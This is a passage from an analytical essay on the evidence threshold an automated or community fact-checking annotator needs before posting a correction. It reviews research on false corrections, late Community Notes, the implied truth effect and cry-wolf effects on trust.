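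Even the size of the benefit is uncertain. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* describes a similar experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the UK. Short corrections slightly reduced belief in false claims in Brazil and India, though often not significantly. The effects in the UK were smaller and not significant. If false corrections are equally weak, the ratio stays the same. But any harm that doesn't depend on persuading readers, such as distress to the person corrected, then matters more in the comparison, which raises the threshold.

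### When the wrong verdict comes from a chatbot

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to an AI's verdicts. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines each, half true and half false. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw professional fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's assessment below every headline, and some could click to reveal that assessment. People in both ChatGPT conditions knew that the assessments came from ChatGPT.

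The assessments came from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Newer models no longer make errors at that rate, but they can still give confident wrong verdicts, and the experiment shows how people might respond to them.

When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, the share of people who believed it fell by 12.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 18.7). When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.12 points (1.7 to 16.4). DeVerna and colleagues report no other significant effects on belief when they break the results down by verdict, including for the 18 headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false.

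*Discernment* is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's assessments did not improve it. The estimated effect was a fall of 4.5 points, with an interval from a 10-point fall to a 0.9-point rise. Yet 18 of ChatGPT's 22 "false" verdicts were right, a precision of 82% if we count each verdict as a correction. We therefore can't judge from precision alone whether an annotator helps, since right corrections may barely change readers' minds while wrong ones do.

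A false correction looks more harmful on this evidence than it did in the European experiments. But the 12.75-point fall rests on four headlines and the 9.12-point rise on two, and the researchers had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, so it would be unwise to calculate a ratio of harms from these figures. Still, the result about uncertain verdicts gives designers reason to doubt that hedging is harmless. ChatGPT often said that a claim was possible but that it had no information about it, which some readers may have taken as mild support.

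Professional fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mainly by confirming true headlines. Belief in true headlines rose by 15.6 points, while belief in false ones hardly changed. An annotator that comments only on posts it thinks are wrong can't provide the benefit of confirming true ones, so the 18 points shouldn't count as the value of correcting false posts.

People who chose to reveal ChatGPT's assessments were also more likely to believe false headlines, even those that ChatGPT had correctly called false. They may have revealed assessments for headlines they already found plausible, so this doesn't show that the assessments misled them. People also choose which posts to ask Grok about, so comparing their beliefs with those of other readers would raise the same problem.

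### Do readers already doubt too much?

Right verdicts may have done so little because many readers already disbelieved the false headlines. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 publications in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. People rated true news as considerably more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32 standard deviations, which Pfänder and Altay call a *skepticism bias*.

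The bias was stronger for headlines with pictures, as news often appears on social media, than for plain text. It was also much stronger for news that went against a reader's politics. Readers showed no significant bias in either direction for news that suited their politics. A false correction of a political post may therefore reach opponents who already doubt the post too much, as well as supporters who don't.

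False corrections push readers further in the direction in which they already err, but whether that makes them worse than missed errors depends on how harm grows with error. In an illustration from Pfänder and Altay, the average accuracy rating on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. The ideal ratings would be 1 and 0, so readers are off by 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news.

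Now suppose a correction, right or wrong, lowers the rating by 0.04, roughly the effect in the European experiments. A false correction increases the error on true news from 0.40 to 0.44, and a right one reduces the error on false news from 0.36 to 0.32. If harm is proportional to the error, the two changes matter equally and the skepticism bias makes no difference. If harm grows with the square of the error, so that large errors are disproportionately bad, the false correction does about 1.24 times as much harm as the right one prevents. That would raise the threshold from 50% to 55%, so even if the bias is real, it does little to justify a threshold of 80 or 90%.

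Pfänder and Altay also argue that rejecting true news may do more damage than accepting false news because people see far more true news. That is a good reason to worry about readers' scepticism in general, but it shouldn't raise an annotator's estimate of C_F, the harm done by each false correction. The number of accurate posts in the feed already affects *p*, the probability that a particular post is false, so including it in C_F would count it twice.

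The bias may not exist for the posts that annotators see. Most of the experiments used false stories that fact-checking websites had already picked out, and these may be unusually easy to reject. In three papers, people instead rated headlines that were collected automatically as news outlets published them, and did so soon after publication. The 10,170 Americans in these studies were worse at telling true from false and erred towards believing too much. New posts are more like these headlines, so the designers of an annotator that works on new posts shouldn't assume that readers are already too sceptical.

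### How people behave after a correction

If correcting a false post makes the person who wrote it more careful in future, the correction has a benefit beyond its effect on readers. This would increase C_M and justify a lower threshold.

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on Twitter, reported in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021). They identified 2,000 users who had shared one of 11 false political articles. Bot accounts that looked like ordinary people then replied politely that the article might not be true, and linked to a debunking by the fact-checking site Snopes.

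MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* reports that in the 24 hours after a correction, the news sources users retweeted became about 1% less accurate and over 1% more partisan, and the language of their retweets became about 3% more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves did not get worse. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested that people retweet with little thought, and that being corrected in public shifts their attention from accuracy to social concerns such as embarrassment. The effects were slightly larger when the correction came from someone who appeared to share the user's party, so political hostility doesn't seem to explain them.

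These changes are small and cover a single day. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) examines a longer period and real Community Notes. Its data cover 19,854 accounts on X, including a comparison group of people who wrote similar posts whose proposed notes X never displayed. The researchers counted what people posted in the four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, and compared this with equivalent periods for the comparison group. After their first displayed note, people wrote about as many original posts as before, with an estimated change of −0.1% (confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%). The number of posts that a GPT model classified as misleading didn't change significantly either.

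The quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts before the note posted 10.2% more after it. Their misleading posts also seem to have risen by 8.3%, but this result was no longer significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. The other three-quarters showed no significant change.

Neither study supports adding a bonus to C_M for improving the author. The first suggests a small deduction, at least for what people share in the hours after a correction. Chuai and colleagues counted only original posts, so they didn't test the effect on retweets. They also had to leave out accounts that no longer existed when they collected the data, so the results omit anyone who left X after receiving a note. Leaving is one of the more serious ways a person might react to an unfair correction.

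None of this shows how people behave when the correction is wrong. Someone who knows their photograph is genuine has more reason to feel wronged than someone who shared a hoax. Researchers could hardly justify posting false corrections under strangers' accurate posts, so the best evidence comes from a setting where software has long rejected well-meaning people's work.

### Newcomers on Wikipedia

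Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, asked why Wikipedia had been losing active editors since 2007. They sampled new editors from each half-year and had experienced volunteers judge the newcomers' first edits without knowing the dates of the edits. The volunteers separated vandals and pranksters from people who were at least trying to contribute, whom the researchers called "desirable newcomers".

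In the first half of 2006, 6.1% of desirable newcomers had at least one early edit reverted (undone) by other editors or bots. A year later the figure was 18.2%. Over the same period, the share of desirable newcomers who were still editing at least two months after they started fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. The share of newcomers who meant well stayed roughly constant from 2006, so a decline in their quality doesn't seem to explain the change.

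The researchers then used a regression to separate the effect of a revert from those of other factors, such as the year and how much the person had edited. Among desirable newcomers, a revert multiplied the odds of staying by 0.61. If the revert was made with an algorithmic tool, the odds were multiplied by a further 0.12. A newcomer with a 25% chance of staying would have a 17% chance after an ordinary revert and about a 2% chance after one made with a tool.

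The 2% figure is very imprecise. The additional effect of the tools was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the data are compatible with anything from almost no additional effect to the loss of nearly every such newcomer. The regression also can't rule out that editors reverted people who were less likely to stay anyway. The "tools" are mostly programs that help a human revert edits quickly, not bots that act alone.

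Not all of these reverts were false corrections. Halfaker and colleagues had the impression that most happened because newcomers misunderstood the community's norms, so many of the edits may have needed fixing. A revert also removes someone's work, whereas a note leaves the post in place. Because of these differences, the numbers can't be applied to social media. But the study supports the idea that an impersonal rejection can drive away someone who was acting in good faith, a loss that experiments on readers don't measure.

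One reason may be that newcomers had nobody to argue with. Wikipedia encourages people to discuss a revert on the article's talk page. When new editors did so in 2010, editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56% of the time. Users of Huggle, a program for very fast reverts, replied 7% of the time on average, and the major bots couldn't reply at all. Even so, 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion with an algorithmic editor that had reverted them.

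Grok can reply to objections, but its reply may not fix the error. It repeated its mistake about Aymeric Caron's Gaza photograph a day after acknowledging it. The accusations against Caron came from other readers, and such accusations can continue even after an annotator withdraws a correction.

### Adding the speaker to the cost ratio

A false correction does more harm to readers as the audience grows, but some of the harm to the person corrected is the same whatever the audience size. Suppose that correcting a false post does 1 unit of good per reader, while correcting an accurate one does 0.9 units of harm per reader and a fixed 1,000 units of harm to the person who wrote it. The 1,000 figure is invented, since nobody has measured that harm on the same scale as the effects on readers.

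If 10,000 people see the correction, a false one does 10,000 units of harm and a right one does 10,000 units of good, so the threshold is 50%. If only 100 people see it, a false one does 1,090 units of harm and a right one does 100 units of good, so the threshold rises to 92%. An annotator that replies to obscure posts, as Grok usually does, may therefore need stronger evidence than one that works on viral posts, even though its mistakes reach fewer people.

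The difference shrinks if the harm to the speaker also grows with the audience, as it presumably did for Caron. If it grew in exact proportion, the threshold would be the same for every post. The harm probably grows more slowly than the audience. Being wrongly corrected in front of a million people is worse than in front of ten, but probably not 100,000 times worse.

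## What does a missed or late correction cost?

Leaving a false post uncorrected does only the harm that a correction would have prevented, which is usually much less than all the harm the post does. A correction can make readers believe the post a little less, as the experiments in the previous chapter found, and can also slow its spread. Two research teams have estimated the effect on spread for Community Notes on X. Both found that a note cuts later reposting by about half but prevents less than a sixth of a post's reposts overall, because most of them happen before the note appears.

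### How a note changes a post's spread

Nobody can observe how far a post with a note would have spread without one, so Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated it in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average matched the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts in the hours before its note appeared. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour early, and the method correctly found no effect during that hour.

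| | Change in the 48 hours after the note | Change in the total since posting |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

We can work out from the two columns that, of every 100 views the average noted post would have had without a note, about 59 came before the note. The note prevented 5 or 6, and the remaining 35 or so came after it. The timing was worse for reposts, about three-quarters of which came before the note.

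Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, used a different method on 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. (Chuai also led the study of corrected users in the previous chapter.) They paired each post that displayed a note with a post that didn't, matching them on topic, sentiment and the author's following, and compared how reposting changed in the two groups around the time of the note. This *difference-in-differences* method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the notes. The groups moved in parallel before the notes appeared, which supports the assumption. In the 12 hours after a note appeared, noted posts received 62.0% fewer reposts than expected. Over a post's first 36 hours, the average reduction was 15.3%.

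The 62% and the 46% measure different things. The 62% is the average drop in the rate of reposting soon after a note, which grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth. The 46% is the drop in the total reposts that noted posts gained over two days, so the most popular posts affect it most. Notes had less effect on accounts with many followers, which may lower that figure. The period studied also matters, because Chuai's team estimated a reduction of only about 25% in the programme's first two months but 70.5% after 21 months. For the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, they quote monthly estimates from Chuai's team of between 45.6% and 55.2%, so the two methods agree fairly well.

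Some people also delete their posts after a note appears. Chuai and colleagues couldn't see when posts were deleted, so they compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below 0.4, the helpfulness score a note must reach before X displays it. Posts on either side of that line should otherwise be similar. The odds of deletion were 103.4% higher above it. If 10% of people would have deleted their posts anyway, displaying a note raises that to about 18%.

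We can't count all of this as benefit, because neither team checked whether each note was right, and a false note presumably also slows an accurate post or persuades its author to delete it. The effect on spread therefore increases C_F, the cost of a false correction, as well as C_M, the cost of a missed error. It's also unclear how much a lost repost is worth. Slaughter and colleagues point out that people may still agree with a post but be less willing to say so publicly. Views, which are closer to what matters for readers, fell much less than reposts.

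Notes also seem less effective on some of the posts people most want corrected. Chuai and colleagues found reductions of 56% to 58% for posts about health, politics and the economy, compared with 62% to 64% for posts about other subjects. The difference is small, but the danger of a health claim doesn't automatically justify a lower threshold for correcting it, because the correction also has to work.

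### A late correction is a partial miss

The tables in the first chapter treat a post as either corrected or not. But a correction that arrives after 59% of a post's views is a missed error for the people who had already seen the post. The imaginary annotator in that chapter corrected 75% of false posts. If its corrections were as late as the notes in Slaughter's data, and all false posts were equally popular, only about 31% of the views of false posts would come after a correction.

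Slaughter and colleagues divided the notes into four equal groups by how long they took to appear:

| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get a quick note may differ from others in ways that also affect their spread, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. But a pattern like this is hard to avoid because posts spread so quickly. Chuai and colleagues found that a typical post gets half of the reposts from its first 36 hours within about six hours. The median displayed note took 18 hours to appear, and the average was 61 hours. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* cites two other averages for X, 26 hours and 65.7 hours. In a simulation by Chuai's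 team, displaying every note two hours after the post would have prevented 53.1% of reposts instead of 15.3%. An AI can draft notes faster, but the drafts still have to wait for human raters.

A very late note may do harm. Posts in the slowest group gained 13.6% more views after the note than their synthetic controls did, and 27% more replies. Likes and reposts didn't rise, so the posts probably didn't gain supporters, but the notes may have drawn attention to claims most people had forgotten.

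A late false correction also misleads fewer readers, so delay doesn't change the threshold if readers are all that matters. But the harm to the person corrected shrinks less, which is why the threshold in the previous chapter's example rose from 50% for an audience of 10,000 to 92% for an audience of 100. Only future readers count towards the audience, so the threshold should rise as a post ages. If a post starts with 10,000 future readers, the annotator should need much stronger evidence to correct it by the time only 100 are left.

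### When to stop gathering evidence

An annotator that responds at once misses evidence that might have arrived an hour later. *QuickStop* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2019) turns this trade-off between speed and evidence into a rule. Its system tracks how a story spreads on Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, but does not analyse the story's content. Each repost is weak evidence, because false stories tend to pass between different kinds of accounts than true ones do. After each repost, the system uses Bayes' theorem to update *p*, the probability that the story is false. It then declares the story false, declares it true or waits for the next repost.

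The model has a cost for each kind of error and a cost *c* for each further period of spread. The cost *c* applies only if the story is false, since the spread of true news does no harm. If *p* is the probability that the story is false, the expected cost of deciding now is the smaller of (1 − *p*) × C_F, for declaring it false, and *p* × C_M, for declaring it true. The expected cost of waiting is *p* × *c* plus the expected cost of the best choice after the next clue. The system waits as long as waiting has the lower expected cost.

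Wei and colleagues proved that the best policy uses two thresholds. The system declares the story false above the upper one, declares it true below the lower one, and keeps watching in between. The thresholds depend on the type of the last repost but not on how much time has passed. The threshold from the second chapter, C_F/(C_F + C_M), lies between them. As *c* rises, the two thresholds move towards it, and they meet there if waiting is never worthwhile. The earlier formula is therefore the rule for an annotator that must decide immediately.

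The researchers tested the system on Weibo stories, half of them false. With a low *c*, it was right 93% of the time after an average of about 15 reposts, while ten other methods were less accurate even with 500. A higher *c* made it faster but less accurate. The system also made more false corrections than misses in almost all cases, which we should expect if delay is penalized only when a story is false. Those false corrections would be a problem in an ordinary feed. If 5% of posts were false and both error rates were as low as 7%, only 41% of the system's corrections would be right.

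For a public annotator, *c* should include only the benefit lost by correcting a post later, not all the harm the post does in the meantime. Suppose an annotator is considering 100 new posts, each with an 85% chance of being false, and a false correction is four times as bad as a missed error. The threshold is 80%, so the simple rule is to correct them all now. This produces 15 false corrections, which together are as bad as 60 missed errors.

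Suppose that by searching for the original sources for an hour, the annotator would clear 12 of the 15 accurate posts, but would also wrongly clear 5 of the 85 false ones. Waiting avoids 12 false corrections, which prevents 48 units of harm. It also adds 5 units of harm from the new missed errors, and the other 80 false posts are corrected an hour late. If half of the remaining spread happens every 5.75 hours, an hour's delay loses about 11% of the benefit of correcting those posts, or 80 × 0.11 = 8.8 units. Waiting therefore does 13.8 units of harm and prevents 48, so the annotator should wait.

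Suppose a second hour would clear two of the three remaining accurate posts and wrongly clear two of the 80 false ones. This saves 8. A correction is now worth only 0.89 of what it was at the start, so the two misses cost 1.8, and the delay to the other 78 corrections costs 7.6. The second hour costs 9.4 in total, so the annotator should stop after the first and post its corrections. (The example assumes that a false correction does the same harm whenever it comes.)

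Whether the annotator should research posts before correcting them depends heavily on how fast they spread. If more than 54% of the benefit of correcting them would disappear in the first hour, the annotator should correct all 100 posts immediately. Wei and colleagues mention a false report, posted from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account in 2013, that explosives had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell 150 points in two minutes, so a correction that took an hour to research would have come far too late.

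The model understates the value of waiting in one respect. QuickStop stops checking a story once it has declared it true, but an annotator that stays silent can still post a correction later if better evidence turns up. Taking back a public correction is harder, as Aymeric Caron's experience with Grok showed.

### Does silence make false posts look true?

If readers expect false posts to carry a correction, they may take a missing correction as a sign that a post is true. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed that even a perfectly rational reader would do this to some extent. In a simplified version of its model, a reader thinks half of 100 headlines are true and fact-checkers label every false headline they examine. If the reader thinks fact-checkers examine 20% of headlines, 10 of the 50 false ones should have labels. Of the 90 unlabeled headlines, 50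 would be true, so the reader should give an unlabeled headline a 56% chance of being true. That chance would be 80% if the reader thought fact-checkers examined 75% of headlines, and only 51% if the reader thought they examined 3%.

In the first of their two experiments, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines in 2017. Some participants saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook used at the time, on six of the false headlines. The warning lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the same participants gave the false headlines without a warning an average rating of 0.229. About a fifth of the people the researchers asked thought that the unlabeled headlines had passed a check.

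In the second experiment, with 1,568 people, researchers put a large red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked whether people would consider sharing each headline. The stamp reduced willingness to consider sharing from 29.8% to 16.1%, but for false headlines without a stamp, willingness rose to 36.2%. When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, the increase for unstamped headlines became a slight decrease.

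*The small effects of short user corrections* tested for the same thing in Brazil, India and the UK, and found no significant effect. Participants saw six false posts about COVID-19, and in two of the three groups a user's comment debunked four of them. Ratings of the other two posts changed by +0.04 on a four-point scale when the comments had no links and by −0.06 when they had links to fact-checks. The changes for true posts were not significant either.

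I think this is most likely because the corrections came from ordinary users. People don't expect strangers to comment on every false post, so a missing correction is little evidence that a post is true. Pennycook's participants saw labels from an organised programme, and in the second experiment the researchers told them that it had checked 75% of the headlines. The comments were also weak, so any side effect would have been hard to detect. In Pennycook's first experiment, the increase was equal to about 0.03 on the four-point scale, which is compatible with the +0.04 for comments without links but less so with the −0.06. The subject and countries also differed, so the later experiment isn't a close replication.

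Community Notes probably fall in between. X displays them officially but doesn't promise to check everything. A missing reply from Grok should mean even less, since Grok usually replies only when someone asks.

The effect makes a missed error somewhat more harmful. In the first experiment, a warning lowered belief in a false headline by 0.033, but when false headlines with and without warnings appeared together, the gap in belief between them was 0.042, about a quarter larger. Belief in accurate headlines without warnings also rose, from 0.530 to 0.542, and an accurate headline that wrongly received a warning would have lost that gain. The effect therefore increases the harm from both missed errors and false corrections, so the threshold hardly changes.

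The effect matters more for whether a programme that labels only some false posts is worth having. Pennycook and colleagues estimated that labels reduced belief in a labelled false headline by about three times as much as they increased belief in an unlabelled one. If both effects stayed the same size however many posts were labelled, labelling fewer than about a quarter of false posts would increase total belief in falsehoods. But their model predicts that the increase for each unlabelled headline shrinks when labels are rare.

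### How much goes uncorrected on Meta's platforms

Mantzarlis found community notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked. The posts without notes included a misleading video about a vaccine for children, a claim that nicotine cures neurological disorders and false accusations of fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts on a given day as it did under its former US fact-checking programme, and that its notes need time to become established. Both may be right, because volunteers can write many notes on claims other than the ones fact-checkers choose.

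*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the roughly 50,000 notes that Meta's US programme produced in a year and a half with the 49.3 million pieces of content that received fact-check labels in the EU in 2025. The gap is mostly due to duplicates. Meta's software automatically labels copies of a claim that fact-checkers have debunked, whereas under Community Notes each copy of a post needs its own note and vote. The comparison shows that an annotator can avoid many missed errors by recognising claims it has already checked, without lowering its threshold. The EU is also a larger market, so the figures can't be used to measure how US coverage has changed.

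A note on Meta's platforms may also achieve less than the fact-check label it replaced. Meta used to reduce the reach of posts that fact-checkers rated false, but it doesn't do this to posts with notes.

Meta began testing Community Notes in Latin America in September 2026. The public can't see the notes in this test, and professional fact-checking continues for now. But Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* quotes Meta's plan for eventually "transitioning our third-party fact checking program". The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. The Board also asked for a review of the American results before any expansion, and said Meta had not yet sent it the criteria for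 choosing countries.

The Oversight Board had explained its reasoning that March in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. It had "serious doubts" about whether notes could deal with harmful misinformation, because Meta publishes so few and they appear so late. Yet it recommended giving more weight to harms that notes cause than to harms they fail to prevent, guidance that Meta acknowledges in its formal response, *Community Notes PAO*. The Board was discussing which countries should have notes, not when a single note should appear, but its advice amounts to saying that a false correction does more harm than a missed one (C_F > C_M). That fits with its defence of fact-checkers, because a programme that avoids false corrections will miss many errors, and someone else has to catch them.

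### The case for a lower threshold

People who want more corrections mostly complain that readers never see the good ones that already exist, not that the standard of evidence is too high. Mündges argues that requiring agreement between opponents gives partisans a veto, so accurate notes on "clear falsehoods on very viral posts" never appear. He thinks such a system may avoid offending partisans but doesn't tackle false information effectively. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told Mantzarlis she worries that "the claims that matter most, especially the polarizing ones, go unnoted". Fact-checkers have a financial interest here, since Meta pays many of them, but the studies of X support their point about delay.

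A study cited by the Oversight Board found that, for 74% of misleading posts on X with accurate proposed notes, users never saw those notes. Somebody had already done the research needed to correct these posts. But to know whether X should lower its threshold, we would also need to know how many wrong notes the same rule held back. The draft note about the Boston protest was among those that X never displayed.

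In a comment to the Board, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network suggested relaxing the rule only for certified fact-checkers. In this "fast lane", the platform might approve their notes automatically or give their votes more weight. If their notes are right more often than other people's, a platform could publish them sooner without accepting a higher risk of error on each one. But it would have to give up the principle that users alone decide which notes appear.

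## Do mistaken corrections cost the corrector its credibility?

The cost formula treats each correction separately, but someone who notices an annotator's mistake may trust its later corrections less, including the right ones. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect, and much of the evidence for it comes from experiments with alarms.

### What false alarms do to trust

People can trust an alarm by acting when it sounds, which is called *compliance*, and by relaxing when it is silent, which is called *reliance*. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, set out Meyer's earlier argument that compliance should depend on precision (the share of alarms that are right) and reliance on the share of silences that are right, which falls as the alarm misses more.

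The imaginary annotator in the first chapter was right 79% of the time when it made a correction and 94% of the time when it stayed silent. If it had made 20 false corrections instead of 4, those figures would have been 43% and 92%. A sensible reader would then stop trusting its corrections but trust its silence almost as much as before.

People in experiments don't behave quite like this. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, a 2006 report that became a journal article in 2007) describes an experiment in which 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge for values outside a safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth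 group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect, and a green or red flash after each trial showed whether their answer had been right.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the alarm | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Participants' d-prime in detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
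| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

Misses did not reduce compliance, since participants responded to the rare true alarms as fast as people with a perfect alarm did. Misses did reduce reliance. Participants kept checking the gauge, and their joystick work suffered. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Participants took four times as long to respond to a true alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first. This alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent, but their joystick work was at least as poor as that of the group with misses. They also detected failures less well than people who had no alarm.

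The alarm that caused this was an extreme case, sounding in 72 of the 80 trials, so participants may have looked at the gauge early because they expected to have to judge it soon. Dixon and colleagues also suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested that explanation by making false alarms and misses equally visible. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red light (target present) or a green light (target absent), and learned the right answer after every image. When 95% of red lights were right, students relied on the green light. When 75% were right, they ignored it, although the green light was right 90% of the time in both cases. Changing the green light's accuracy did not significantly change how they responded to the red one. False alarms again damaged trust in both lights, so being easier to see can't be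 the whole reason.

A lower threshold doesn't always make people perform worse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a collision alert that made 10 false alarms and 10 misses for every 80 aircraft. A second experiment used a lower threshold, with 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The pilots complied less with the alerts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at a simultaneous steering task.

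The lower threshold was a good trade-off there because more than half of the aircraft were on a collision course, so precision fell only from 78% to 72%. In a feed of 1,000 posts, 50 of them false, the same change in error rates would prevent about 7 missed errors but add about 168 false corrections.

People's reported trust also varies less than one might expect from the cry-wolf story. In a target-recognition experiment, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found no difference in trust between a system with many false alarms and one with few, when the two were equally reliable overall. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which misses and false alarms damaged trust about equally if both were easy to spot. An annotator's false corrections are usually easier to spot than its misses,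 because a false correction stays under the post with the annotator's name on it, while a missed error looks like any other post without a note.

The two kinds of trust also differ in value. Relying on an annotator's silence makes posts without a note seem more believable, which is the implied truth effect from the previous chapter. Most false posts on X and Instagram get no note, so readers there would benefit if a mistaken correction taught them not to rely on silence. The harm comes from lost compliance, because readers then disregard corrections that are right.

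### When people go on believing wrong advice

Because a note states what is true rather than only prompting people to look, it is more like a decision aid (a system that recommends an answer) than an alarm. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults correctly several times in a row, then failed without warning. When it failed, it gave some participants no advice and others wrong advice.

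Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People without advice took longer and made somewhat more mistakes, while people with wrong advice tended to follow it. So false alarms are worse than missed alarms, and wrong advice is worse than no advice, but for nearly opposite reasons. False alarms do harm when people stop believing the system, while wrong advice does harm because people still believe it.

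Credibility makes an annotator's right corrections more useful and its mistakes more harmful. If readers trust it less after a false correction, the next false correction will mislead fewer of them. This benefit is small for an annotator with high precision, but it partly offsets the harm of losing trust.

### Readers rarely find out

In the alarm experiments, people repeatedly learned within seconds whether an alarm had been right, whereas someone who sees a wrong note on X usually reads it once and scrolls on.

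*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant's earlier mistakes make it less persuasive. Participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The study then measured whether it could persuade participants in the fifth.

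When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, they followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that track record made no difference without feedback. Participants hadn't noticed that the assistant was wrong four times in a row, so those errors didn't make them less likely to follow it.

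A separate group of students got fewer than half of these questions right, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant against. People correcting each other online sometimes know much more about the subject. Anyone on Boston Common during the protest in October 2025, for example, knew that the draft note about it was wrong. But some evidence suggests that readers of social media labels are equally forgiving of mistakes. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, one group saw some labels on the wrong images and some AI images without labels, but still used the labels to judge whether posts were true.

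The mistakes that become known are unrepresentative. News organisations looked into Grok's errors about photographs from Gaza because the pictures mattered, and they could prove the errors because agencies keep records of their photographs. A wrong note about an obscure statistic may never reach a reader who knows better. An annotator's reputation therefore depends on the false corrections that people discover, which may be a small share of the total.

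It's less clear that an annotator can regain lost credibility. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues tended to rely heavily on the assistant from the start. A good record did more to preserve that trust than to increase it, while evidence of mistakes reduced it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, found something similar when 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI caught the mistake. Participants then trusted the adviser less, even though every schedule ended up correct, but they didn't trust the AI more. Each person saw only one interaction, so the study can't rule out that trust builds up slowly.

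### Does a right correction cost trust too?

Readers may also distrust a corrector who is right. In the first of two studies in Stein and Meyersohn's *Readers trust journalists less when they debunk rather than confirm claims*, participants rated how likely eight political and economic claims were to be true, then read a real fact-check of one of them. One false claim was that congressional salaries had risen 231% in 30 years. About 22% of participants expressed strong distrust of the journalist when the fact-check debunked a claim, compared with about 10% when it confirmed one.

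The second study in Dolan (2024), *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation*, used companies' claims about their products and didn't call the articles fact-checks, but the pattern was the same. Each study had 691 participants. Both liberals and conservatives distrusted debunkers more, as did people who had already suspected that the claim was false and people whose minds the article had changed. Participants found debunkings more surprising, wanted more evidence for them and were more likely to think that the journalist was exploiting the story.

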